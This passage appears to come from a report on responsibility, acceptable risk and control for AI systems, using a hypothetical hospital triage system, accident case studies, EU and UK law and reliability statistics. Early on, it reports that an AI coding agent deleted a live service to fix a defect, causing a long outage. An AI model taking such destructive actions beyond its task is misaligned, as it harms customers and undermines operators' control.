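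One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of water in part of the cooling system. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Another valve, left closed after a test two days earlier, blocked the backup water, and no indicator in the control room was linked to it. The operators had to infer the reactor's water level from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

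Within two weeks the *Los Angeles Times* ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the plant's managers had known about the clogging for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down, and they had told workers to cut corners when testing the valves. The designers had built a control room that misled the operators. These were also human errors, made by people who had more control than the operators. Elish's cases show how the pattern arises, but a handful of famous accidents cannot show how common it is.

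Medsker and Virmani see the same pattern in a failure at Amazon in December 2025. Engineers had assigned Kiro, an AI coding agent, to fix a defect in a service that tracks customers' costs. The agent deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed this to user error, because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani reply that no human could have prevented the failure. That seems too strong, because someone could have narrowed the permissions beforehand. Amazon also had a rule that two people must approve such changes, but nobody had extended it to AI agents. The human failure was therefore largely in not setting limits in advance, which was not necessarily the engineer's job.

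### A role-responsibility analysis

Ryan and colleagues have developed a method for finding badly assigned duties before an accident. They apply it to a system that they are building themselves, which predicts whether a patient with type II diabetes is at high or low risk of a related condition, or of an event such as a heart attack, within six months. A doctor sees the prediction during a consultation and is free to disregard it. The analysis should involve doctors, software engineers, safety specialists and lawyers, and it runs roughly as follows:

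1. List everyone who takes part in developing and operating the system, including organisations and the AI system itself.
2. List what they do and produce in operation, such as records, predictions and treatment decisions, along with their legal duties.
3. Work back to the development tasks on which these depend, such as collecting training data.
4. Draw a diagram that links each task to whoever performs it and whoever uses the result.
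5. Go through the tasks with a set of guidewords and ask how each kind of failure would affect safety. A task may be missing, insufficient, incorrect, badly timed, duplicated or in conflict with another, assigned to the wrong person, or assigned to someone who already has too much to do.
6. Add tasks that would prevent or reduce the problems, give each one to somebody, and repeat the analysis.

The team already found a gap at the fourth step. The diagram includes good practice for developing medical AI, but they could not name anyone whose job was to establish it.

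At the fifth step, the team applied the word "insufficient" to the patient database and found that some kinds of patient were poorly represented and that values were missing, so the system might do badly for similar patients. The team gave the developer the task of assessing the data and compensating where possible. Applying the same word to the software tools, the team found that bugs could distort predictions without anyone noticing, so somebody had to assess the tools. The word "conflict" covered cases where the doctor and the system disagree, whichever is right.

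Ryan and colleagues publish an extract of seven problems with their remedies, and five of the remedies depend on the doctor. She is expected to study the system's explanations, talk to the patient, follow the patient's progress and put her own expertise first. They recognise that this could overload her and lengthen consultations, and that the system might increase her burden of risk when it was supposed to reduce it. They fear she could become a "liability sink", a concept similar to Elish's crumple zone. Four of the five remedies also rely on the system's explanations, but the fifth exists because those explanations may offer little insight. An analyst who applied the converse rule would return several of these tasks to the developer.

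The team also applied the method retrospectively to a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The car's software kept changing its classification of the woman, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Each time, it lost the record of her path, so it could not predict where she was going and warned the safety driver too late. The driver, who was supposed to take over in an emergency, was distracted.

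On the diagram, the late warning leads back to poor risk analysis at Uber. The company had also deactivated an automatic braking system and did little to monitor whether its drivers were paying attention. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with the victim's family, so no court ruled on its civil liability. Ryan and colleagues do consider the driver blameworthy. A person can therefore be at fault and still receive more blame than her share of control justifies.

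Ryan and colleagues have had experts review the method, but they have not yet shown that it prevents accidents. It is better at finding duties that nobody has than at ranking existing ones, because it does not weigh how much each failure contributes. A long diagram can therefore make a trivial lapse look as important as a fatal one.

### Dividing the duties in the hospital

The table below uses the same approach to divide responsibility for the hypothetical triage system. It has no row for the software because, as Porter and colleagues argue, an AI system can have tasks but not moral or legal duties.

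| Party | What it controls | What it must see to | What evidence it owes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Training data, the model, updates and instructions | The system ranks dangerous cases reliably in the conditions for which the provider sells it | Test results for different groups of patients, known weaknesses, a record of versions, and notice of changes |
| Hospital managers (deployer) | Purchase, staffing, local rules, and whether the system stays on | The system works for this hospital's patients, urgent patients reach a doctor, and someone checks the results, including at weekends | Local trial results for the regulator, missed cases for the provider, and known weaknesses for the staff |
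| Triage nurses and doctors (operators) | Whom they examine and when they overrule a ranking | They act on signs of danger that they can see, whatever the ranking | A record of overruled rankings, with reasons, for the managers |
| Regulator | Approval, conditions of use, inspection and withdrawal | Providers sell only systems with adequate evidence behind them | Clear standards, reasons for approval, and warnings based on failures elsewhere |

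The last column matters because each party depends on what the others know. The nurses cannot watch for a weakness nobody has told them about. The provider may never learn that a patient its system ranked as safe collapsed two hours later, unless the hospital reports it.

Suppose that a year after the purchase, the provider retrains the model on data from other hospitals and installs the new version without telling the hospital. The new version misses fewer dangerous cases on average, but it misses more at this hospital, which has unusually many elderly patients. Neither party can meet its duty alone, because the provider doesn't know how the new version performs here, and the hospital, which could find out, doesn't know that the model has changed.

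The provider should therefore announce the update, say what has changed and supply its own test results. The hospital should try the new version on its past cases before relying on it, and should be able to keep or restore the old one in the meantime. If the provider installs the update without telling anyone, it is in breach, because it has taken away the hospital's means of checking. But managers who signed a contract allowing unannounced updates are also in breach, since they gave up control they needed.

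Responsibilities are harder to assign when a repair is urgent. If the old version has a dangerous fault, waiting for a local trial may lead to more deaths than installing the new version at once. The provider then owes the hospital an immediate warning, and the hospital may have to turn the system off or accept the repair and watch the results closely. The contract should specify who makes this decision, since there may be nobody to ask at night.

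### How people assign responsibility

Ordinary people may not divide responsibility in this way. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha tested this with decisions about whether to release defendants on bail. They drew 100 real cases from a set of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom the courts had assessed with COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending. In one study, a human judge followed advice from either an AI program or another judge. In the other, which was fictional, either an AI program or a human judge made the decision. After attention checks, the studies had 200 and 194 participants, all US residents.

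Each participant read eight cases, four with a human and four with an AI program in the role under study. The cases varied in whether the advice or decision was to grant bail and whether the defendant reoffended within two years. Participants then rated statements covering eight senses of responsibility on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. These senses included having the task of protecting the defendant's rights, having the authority or skill to do so, deserving blame, and owing compensation.

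In both studies, participants assigned tasks, authority, skills and obligations more strongly to humans than to AI programs, by more than 0.2 points in each case. They rated humans and AI programs similarly on causing the outcome, deserving blame and owing compensation. Human decision-makers received 0.46 points more praise than AI ones. Participants agreed most strongly that the adviser or decision-maker should justify what it did. Human advisers scored 0.17 points higher on this than AI advisers, but human and AI decision-makers did not differ significantly.

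Participants thought the software owed less than the humans beforehand but blamed it about as much afterwards. On Duff's view, this makes little sense, because people are answerable only for what they were responsible for. Participants may have been using "blame" loosely. Their ratings of blame and causation tended to rise and fall together, and Lima and colleagues think the software and the humans were blamed similarly because participants saw them as equally a cause of the outcome. Blame and compensation also received the lowest ratings of all, so the similarity does not mean that participants were eager to condemn the software.

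Lima and colleagues acknowledge that if people blame software, its makers and users may find it easier to avoid scrutiny. Their studies cannot show whether this happens, because participants rated only the adviser or the decision-maker, and never the company that wrote the program, the court that bought it or the judge who followed its advice. The samples were also younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population, and bail is an unusual setting. Lima and colleagues report that some of their results conflict with earlier work on self-driving cars and medicine.

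### Two legal allocations

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers, and classifies some uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, as high-risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, test it, write instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess its conformity with the rules before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also ensure that the input data are suitable, but only to the extent that it controls them. This last duty ties responsibility to control, and the requirement to give overseers training and authority puts the converse rule into law.

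Under the Act, a provider that substantially modifies a high-risk system must assess it again, unless the original assessment covered the change in advance. A hospital that makes such a modification takes on the provider's duties. These duties therefore depend on what counts as substantial. If a provider described monthly retraining in its original assessment, the retraining could go ahead without a new assessment, even if it made the system worse for one hospital's patients.

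These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for many high-risk systems were due to begin. According to the Council of the EU, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The later date covers products such as medical devices, so the hospital's date may depend on how the provider sells the software. The hospital already has a moral duty to its patients, but until the legal duties apply, it will have to secure much of what it needs through its contract with the provider.

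The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers only road vehicles and assigns more specific duties. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. If the vehicle can travel with nobody ready to take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act calls a person in the driving seat the "user-in-charge". While the vehicle is driving itself, this person is generally immune from prosecution for the way it drives but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.

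The vehicle may prompt the user-in-charge to take over. It must then give them enough time to do so and be able to deal safely with the situation if they fail to respond. Once that time has passed, they are responsible for the driving again. In effect, Parliament has made people criminally responsible for the driving only after they have had a fair chance to control it. The immunity would not have helped a safety driver like the one in Tempe, because it covers only authorised vehicles and hers was a test vehicle.

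The Act became law in May 2024, but most of the scheme depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots starting in spring 2026.

The British approach protects the operator better. Under the AI Act, the hospital must give the nurse training and authority, but she has no comparable immunity if she follows a bad ranking. The British rule would be difficult to copy in a hospital, though, because it relies on a clear handover. A car can record when driving passes from the software to a person. In triage, the nurse and the software contribute to the same decision, and she can see the patient throughout. A fair rule for her would have to depend on what she could have noticed and how much time she had.

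## Setting an acceptable level of risk and showing it is met

No triage system will catch every dangerous case, so the hospital has to make a moral decision about how many misses it can accept and then check, mostly with statistics, whether the system stays within that limit. A carefully measured miss rate can look reassuring and still be too high, and a strict limit does not protect patients if the hospital never checks whether the system meets it.

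### The drunk driver and the sober driver

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks separate acceptable from unacceptable risk by comparing a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident when the sun dazzles her. The drunk driver notices less of what matters on the road and reacts too slowly, so he exposes everyone near him to excessive risk. The sober driver is not to blame for her accident, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks conclude that the risk she posed was morally acceptable.

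On this view, the outcome doesn't settle whether a risk was acceptable. Knowing that a hospital had one death in its waiting room in a year, or none, doesn't prove whether its standard was high enough.

The comparison is less useful for finding where the limit lies. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reason that if an accident is blameless, the risk behind it was acceptable. But people can also be blameless because they don't know about the danger. In Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's own example, the owner of a sabotaged car is not to blame for driving it, yet nobody would call the risk acceptable. A hospital that used blamelessness as its test could lower its standard by learning less about its software. The standard therefore has to describe how likely a failure is, how bad it would be, and who would suffer it.

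It also matters whether those people agreed to the risk. Dakota Digital Academy's *a duty to use autonomous vehicles* includes informed consent and voluntariness among the factors engineers use to judge whether a risk is acceptable. Someone who buys a self-driving car has at least chosen it, but a patient who arrives by ambulance has not chosen the triage software and probably has no other hospital to go to. That is a reason to hold the software to a stricter standard.

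### As safe as which human?

The most popular standard is that a machine should be at least as safe as a human. It is easy to state, and it gives a definite number in the hypothetical hospital, where doctors miss 100 of the 1,000 dangerous cases a year. Any system that misses fewer than 100 would pass.

A comparison with "a human" depends on which human is meant. Accident statistics include crashes caused by drunk drivers, so a car that only matched the average driver would be more dangerous than a sober, attentive person. The hospital's figure of 100 is also an average, covering experienced doctors at noon and exhausted ones at four in the morning. Perhaps half the misses happen at night, and the hospital might be able to prevent those by changing the rota, without buying software.

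Parity can also be too lenient when the provider could readily do better. If a month's more work would cut the misses from 90 to 50, 90 would be hard to defend, even though it beats the doctors. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks give a related reason to be stricter with machines. We may forgive people for flaws that come with being human, such as tiredness, but we need not forgive a comparable flaw in a machine if its makers could have left it out. In other settings parity is too strict. A remote clinic with no doctor at night might reasonably use a system that is worse than a doctor, because its patients would otherwise have nobody.

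MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke (2025), in *Responsibility before freedom*, argue that low risk cannot excuse harm. They are criticizing Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, whom they read as saying that once a machine's risk is tolerable, we can treat its failures as accidents. They give the example of an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average. If she commits a moral wrong, they argue, her good record does not make her less responsible for it or turn it into an accident.

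Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that machines may have to meet a higher standard than humans, but this answers only part of the criticism. The employee could have the best record in the company and still be at fault for what she did, so raising the standard doesn't help.

A risk standard determines whether the hospital may use the system, but not whether someone is to blame for a particular failure. Suppose the provider knows that its software sometimes misreads a blood-pressure field, but doesn't fix the fault because the total number of misses is still under the limit. If a patient dies because of that fault, the low total doesn't excuse the provider. MirzaeiGhazi and Stenseke are right about that patient, but the low total can still be a good reason to use the system.

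Even if a system is good enough to use, the hospital may not have to use it. Dakota Digital Academy points out that a duty needs a higher standard of proof than a permission, because failing in a duty is automatically wrong. A system that missed 99 cases instead of 100 would hardly oblige the hospital to buy it, but one proven to miss only 50 would be much harder to turn down.

### Fewer misses, but not for everyone

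Suppose the hospital's new system cuts the misses from 100 to 50. The managers then look at the 200 dangerous cases among patients over 80 and find that misses in this group have risen from 20 to 40. The figures are illustrative.

| Who ranks the patients | Misses among 800 younger dangerous cases | Misses among 200 dangerous cases over 80 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
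| AI system for everyone | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| AI system for younger patients, doctors for those over 80 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An elderly patient with a dangerous condition used to have a 10% chance of being missed, and now has a 20% chance. For a younger patient, the chance has fallen from 10% to just over 1%. If only the total number of missed cases counts, the system is a clear success. But the elderly patients can reasonably complain that the hospital, without asking them, has made them less safe to make other people safer.

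The last row makes the complaint much stronger. Reception staff know every patient's age, so the hospital could let doctors go on ranking the patients over 80. That would halve the misses in that group and bring the total down to 30. Using the system for everyone is worse than this, both for patients over 80 and overall. Defending it by pointing to the fall from 100 misses to 50 would compare it with the wrong alternative.

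The choice is harder when the hospital can't separate the groups. The system might do badly with people who have a rare condition that nobody has diagnosed, or there might be too few doctors to rank the elderly patients by hand, which would mean about 14 a day if 5,000 of the 50,000 patients are over 80. The hospital must then choose between 50 misses with the system and 100 without it. Refusing the system would leave 70 younger patients a year unrecognised to spare 20 older ones.

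A partial defence of the system is that most of the younger patients will be over 80 one day, so almost everyone gains more over a lifetime than they lose. This doesn't help people who are already over 80, and the defence would fail completely if the disadvantaged group were women or people with dark skin, because they would never be in the group that benefits.

So the total can't be the whole standard. Simpson and Müller's condition that society should minimise the risk to each person, as well as the total, supports this. A workable rule for the hospital would require the system to miss fewer than 5% of dangerous cases overall and, in any group the hospital can identify, no more than the 10% that doctors miss. The second requirement allows unequal benefits. If misses among the elderly fell from 20 to 18 while everyone else gained far more, the hospital would still not have made the elderly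 worse off.

### How fifty-nine cases can be enough

Testing the system against this rule requires agreement on what is being tested. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim of reliability is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, the conditions of use, and evidence. At the hospital, failure might mean that a patient with a dangerous condition waits more than ten minutes for a doctor. The conditions would include the kinds of patient, the staffing and the software version. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks the information to answer and refers the case to a human, which is sensible provided that the human has time to review it.

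Suppose the hospital wants 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%, and will accept the system only if it misses no dangerous cases in the test. A short calculation gives the number of dangerous cases the test must include.

Take a system that just fails the standard, with a true miss rate of exactly 5%. It catches any one dangerous case with a probability of 0.95. If the cases are independent of one another, it catches *n* in a row with a probability of 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The hospital wants the chance that such a system passes by luck to be no more than 5%:

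0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4

The test therefore needs 59 dangerous cases. A system with a higher miss rate would be even less likely to pass. For small rates, the rule of three gives approximately the number of cases needed by dividing three by the rate to be ruled out. Here, three divided by 0.05 is 60, which is close enough to 59.

The 95% describes the test, not the chance that a system which passes is good. If a provider sent the hospital a hundred systems that all missed exactly 5%, about five of them would pass.

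The test can also reject good systems. A system that misses only 2% of dangerous cases has just a 30% chance of getting through 59 of them without a miss, so the hospital would usually reject it. Allowing a few misses helps, but requires more cases. With 153 dangerous cases and at most three misses allowed, a system that misses 5% still passes less than one time in twenty, while one that misses 2% passes about 63% of the time.

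At this hospital, 59 dangerous cases arrive in about three weeks and 153 in eight. Only one patient in 50 has a dangerous condition, so the staff must follow about 3,000 patients to find 59, including patients the system sent to the waiting room who later went home. If one of them collapses the next day and goes to another hospital, the system's ranking will look correct unless somebody checks.

The hospital must also set the rules before testing starts. If it responds to a miss by repeating the whole test on new patients, a 5% system gets two chances to pass by luck, and the probability that it passes at least once is nearly 10%.

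None of this establishes the miss rate for elderly patients. A random sample of 59 dangerous cases would include only about twelve from this group. To show that the group's miss rate is below the doctors' 10%, the hospital needs 29 dangerous cases from it without a miss, which take about seven and a half weeks to arrive. Smaller groups take longer to provide enough cases, and very small ones may never do so.

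The calculation assumes that one miss makes another no more likely. Real misses may cluster, because a new form at reception or an outbreak of flu affects many patients at once. Adding a second AI system as a check can also protect patients less than its miss rate suggests. If two systems each missed 5% of cases independently, both would miss only 0.25%, or two or three dangerous cases a year. In the worst case, both would miss the same 50 patients. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying the two rates requires evidence that the systems fail independently.

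### When failures are rare

Showing that a system is safe enough takes much more testing when the failure is a rare death. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than people do. American drivers at the time were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same reasoning as above, the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a single death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

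Even that would show only that the rate was probably no worse than the human one. Estimating the rate to within 20% would require data on roughly 96 deaths, which the testing is supposed to help prevent. The fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to collect that data, which would take 400 years.

The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. To show that the system causes fewer than one death per 10,000 patients, it needs about 30,000 patients without such a death, which takes seven months. Showing fewer than one death per 100,000 takes six years. The provider will update the software many times over those years, and Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about one version may no longer be valid for the next. If the provider retrains the model every month, the hospital gets only a month of evidence about each version.

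Other industries set even stricter targets. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions the aviation target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that an aircraft design meets this target through flight alone would take three billion hours without a catastrophe, or over 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The evidence therefore has to come largely from what engineers know about the design and its parts.

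Engineers can also make failures happen sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three ways to accelerate a test: running the system through more cases, feeding it harder or corrupted inputs, and making its environment worse. The hospital could replay ten years of records, delete the blood pressure from some of them, and slow down the computer network. This is a good way to discover how the system fails and whether anyone notices, but a poor way to estimate how often it will fail, because the testers have decided how common the hard cases are.

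### When the test and the job differ

All these calculations apply to patients like those in the test. A well-known case from American hospitals shows how much that matters. Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, offered hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the model against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 and 2019.

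Wong and colleagues measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would get this right half the time. Epic's material reported between 76% and 83%, whereas Wong and colleagues found 63%. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. They defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the figures are not fully comparable. That is some defence of the model, but it would not much help a hospital that had bought it because of the higher figures.

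Epic has since revised the model, so these results don't show how current products perform. But the causes of such a drop remain. A new hospital may have older patients, record symptoms differently or treat people sooner. Burton, Habli and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gaps* (2019) that nobody can fully specify in advance the conditions a system will face in an open environment, such as a city street. The environment is too complex and keeps changing, partly because people adapt to the machines.

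Burton and colleagues think machine learning only moves the problem of specifying the right behaviour. Engineers can train a system on examples without listing every situation, but they then have to show that the learned behaviour is right. The paper describes a vision system that gives an 83% probability that part of an image contains a pedestrian. A test on that frame would have been reassuring, but in the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, the system lowers the probability to 26% and gives a road sign a higher one.

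The hospital should therefore run the test on its own patients. It can do this safely at first by having the system rank patients without showing anyone the rankings, while the doctors work as before. The test still differs from actual use, where nurses may examine patients less carefully once they can see the rankings.

### How reliable current AI agents are

Much recent research on reliability concerns AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in many steps. Developers usually report what share of tasks an agent completes. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this share leaves out most of what engineers in dangerous industries mean by reliability. They measure four other things:

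- *Consistency* is whether the agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness* is whether it still works when someone rephrases the request or a tool breaks down.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and is lower when it is about to fail.
- *Safety*, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks rules such as checking a customer's identity, and how much harm results.

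The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. One contains 165 general research tasks, and the other simulates an airline's customer service. Each agent tried each task five times.

The score for consistent outcomes is (2*p* − 1)² for each task, where *p* is the share of successful attempts. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and one that succeeds four times scores 0.36. A single failure lowers the score sharply, which suits a hospital. An agent that fails all five times also scores 1, so the score makes sense only alongside the success rate.

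Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, much less than accuracy. It improved moderately in customer service and hardly at all on the research tasks. Agents often failed at tasks they had completed on another attempt. They handled broken tools well but could still fail when someone worded the same request differently. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so.

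The newest models broke fewer rules, and their average confidence was closer to their average success rate. But on the research tasks, they had become no better at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. That ability is more useful for triage, because a nurse gains little from knowing that the system is right 95% of the time if it expresses the same confidence when it is wrong.

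Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity, with a minor violation counting a quarter as much as a severe one. They keep this score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the rest of the time would look fine on average. The multiplication has the same problem, because it treats four minor violations as equal to one severe one, even though making four patients with sprained ankles wait too long is not as bad as missing one heart attack.

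The study has limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It covers two sets of tasks, with one software framework for each, and another AI model judged the violations. The customer-service set has only 26 tasks, because 24 of the original 50 contained errors. None of the tasks is medical. The results are good evidence that success rates can rise without reliability improving, but they show little about how any particular triage system would perform.

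Figures from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, show how much the length of task a model can do depends on the success rate required. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that both come from a curve relating the probability of success to the logarithm of the human time.

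METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%. Newer models can do much longer tasks, but for this one, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the horizon by more than a factor of ten. If the same curve continued, the horizon at 95% would be about two minutes.

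That last figure is only a rough guide. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking them 30. In that range, a small change in the success rate could change the horizon a lot. An 80% horizon also doesn't distinguish between a model that fails one attempt in five at every task and a model that always fails the same fifth of the tasks. A hospital could plan around the second pattern if it knew which tasks the model would fail.

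Most of METR's tasks have been ones that a computer can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, its latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker where the work needs judgement. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The commentator Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's data on real work inside the company show the 80% horizon growing far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He relies on a few companies' own figures and uses hardly any from Anthropic, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It is much more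 certain that real work, including triage, is messier than a test.

### What the driverless-car figures show

Driverless taxis are among the few AI systems with both a long record of public use and a human record to compare it with. Waymo runs them in several American cities. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers its driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

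These are large differences, and it would take a lot of bias to produce them from nothing. Comparing the two records is still difficult:

- People often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even light contact. Researchers can correct for this only with estimates. The problem makes Waymo look worse than it is, and matters less for serious crashes.
- Waymo's cars are newer than the average car, so some of the difference may come from better brakes and bodywork.
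- The human figure includes drunk, tired and reckless drivers. Beating it does not show that the software drives better than a sober and careful person.
- The authors work for Waymo. The company publishes its crash data, so outsiders can check the analysis, but the choice of comparison was the company's.

The study also can't establish much about deaths. At the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used, one would expect only 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles, and 1.4 in the 127 million miles that Waymo's published total had reached by September 2025. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would drive 127 million miles without a death about one time in four. Serious injuries are a reasonable substitute because they are more frequent and usually have similar causes, but any conclusion about deaths drawn from them is an inference.

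Some substitutes are much worse, such as the counts of "disengagements" (occasions when a test car left self-driving mode) that California used to be known for. A disengagement is not a crash, and a cautious company may have more of them because its test drivers take over early. Raw counts also make the companies that drive furthest look worse, so when Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019, they calculated the rate per mile and how it changed each month.

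Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, nearly twice the margin of error in the simplest model. But that model assumes that disengagements occur independently, and the variation was about twice what it predicts. After Pan and colleagues allowed for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's improvement from no change, though they still could for two other companies, Cruise and Pony AI. If the hospital's misses also cluster, an apparent improvement over a few months may well be noise.

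### What a safety case is

Since testing alone can't prove that rare disasters are rare enough, engineers combine it with other evidence in a safety case. Following ISO 26262, an international standard for road vehicles, Burton and colleagues describe a safety case as a valid, evidence-based justification for a set of claims about the safety of a system's function in a particular context. It also has to justify the residual risk, which is the danger that remains after all precautions.

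For the hospital, the main claim might be that using version 3 of the system for adult patients, with at least two triage nurses on duty, meets the limits for all patients and for each group. The managers would then break this into smaller claims and attach evidence to each:

1. The definition of a dangerous case is medically sound, and the doctors who reviewed it agree.
2. The system misses fewer than 5% of such cases here, according to a trial on the hospital's own patients.
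3. It misses no more than 10% in any group the hospital has identified, with a separate count for each.
4. If the software stops or lacks information, a nurse ranks the patient, and the staff have practised this.
5. These claims hold only for this version and these conditions, and the hospital will repeat the relevant tests if either changes.

Part of the benefit comes from writing the safety argument down, because an outsider can then see that the third claim rests on eleven patients in one group, or that nobody has practised at night what the fourth describes. Writing it down also makes restrictions explicit. Burton and colleagues report that developers limit automated cars to certain roads and weather because they can argue for safety in those conditions. These limits make the cars less useful. A triage system that excludes children is likewise easier to justify, but it doesn't help children.

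A safety case is no stronger than its assumptions, and in an open environment nobody can show that the list of assumptions is complete. For example, it will not include a new infection that reaches the district overnight. The people who write the case also usually want the system approved, and someone looking for reasons why a system is safe will tend to find them. The hospital should therefore ask someone with no stake in the purchase to look for reasons why the system is unsafe.

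Some standards also leave out important dangers. ISO 26262 covers only hazards that arise when a vehicle malfunctions. But a system can be dangerous while working as its makers built it, as when a triage system ranks an elderly man as safe because its training data contained few people like him. Burton and colleagues note that engineers were extending the standard to cover hazards that arise without a malfunction, though at the time of writing this work concentrated on driver assistance and had not reached highly automated driving.

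A safety case also cannot determine how much residual risk is acceptable. It can show that the system will probably miss fewer than 50 patients a year, but engineering cannot settle whether 50 is too many or whether it is acceptable for the elderly to bear more of the risk than others. Burton and colleagues call for a wider discussion to reach agreement on these questions. In the hospital, that discussion should include patients and take place before the managers see the test results, because they may otherwise be tempted to accept whatever number the system achieved.

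## Securing control over what the system does

A hospital that has tested its triage system against a strict standard still needs a way to change the system's results when something goes wrong. How much control it needs depends on how much control the duty to prevent harm presupposes. Philosophers have mostly studied control as a condition for blame, so their answers need some adapting to apply to prevention.

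### How much control the duty requires

Fischer and Ravizza distinguish regulative control from guidance control. People have regulative control if they could have acted otherwise or brought about a different outcome. Guidance control requires only that an action come from a process that is the person's own and responds to reasons. A standard example is a learner driver whose instructor has a second set of controls. She turns right because she wants to, and the instructor does nothing. If she had tried to turn left, he would have steered the car to the right. She has no regulative control over where the car goes, but she guides it to the right for her own reasons. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is enough for blame.

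Van de Poel and Sand extend this idea to prospective responsibility. A hospital would need regulative control to guarantee that every dangerous case reached a doctor in time, whatever happened, and no hospital has that. Van de Poel and Sand require only that the responsible person can monitor a process and intervene in it so as to ensure the result in normal circumstances, which takes only guidance control. The hospital therefore doesn't have to choose each patient's place in the queue, but it lacks the control that the duty presupposes if its checks could never change who gets seen.

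Khomkhunsorn (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI*, similarly distinguishes strong control, which is full and direct, from weak control, which is partial or indirect. Khomkhunsorn argues that Matthias found a responsibility gap because he demanded strong control. In Khomkhunsorn's view, weak control is enough to make someone responsible, and there is little justification for building systems that nobody can control at all.

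The hospital may have enough control over the system to be responsible for it, but too little to keep patients safe. If it can stop using the system only by cancelling the contract with three months' notice, it has some indirect control and cannot claim to be powerless. But that control does not protect patients who arrive before the notice period ends.

### Taking on a responsibility before having control

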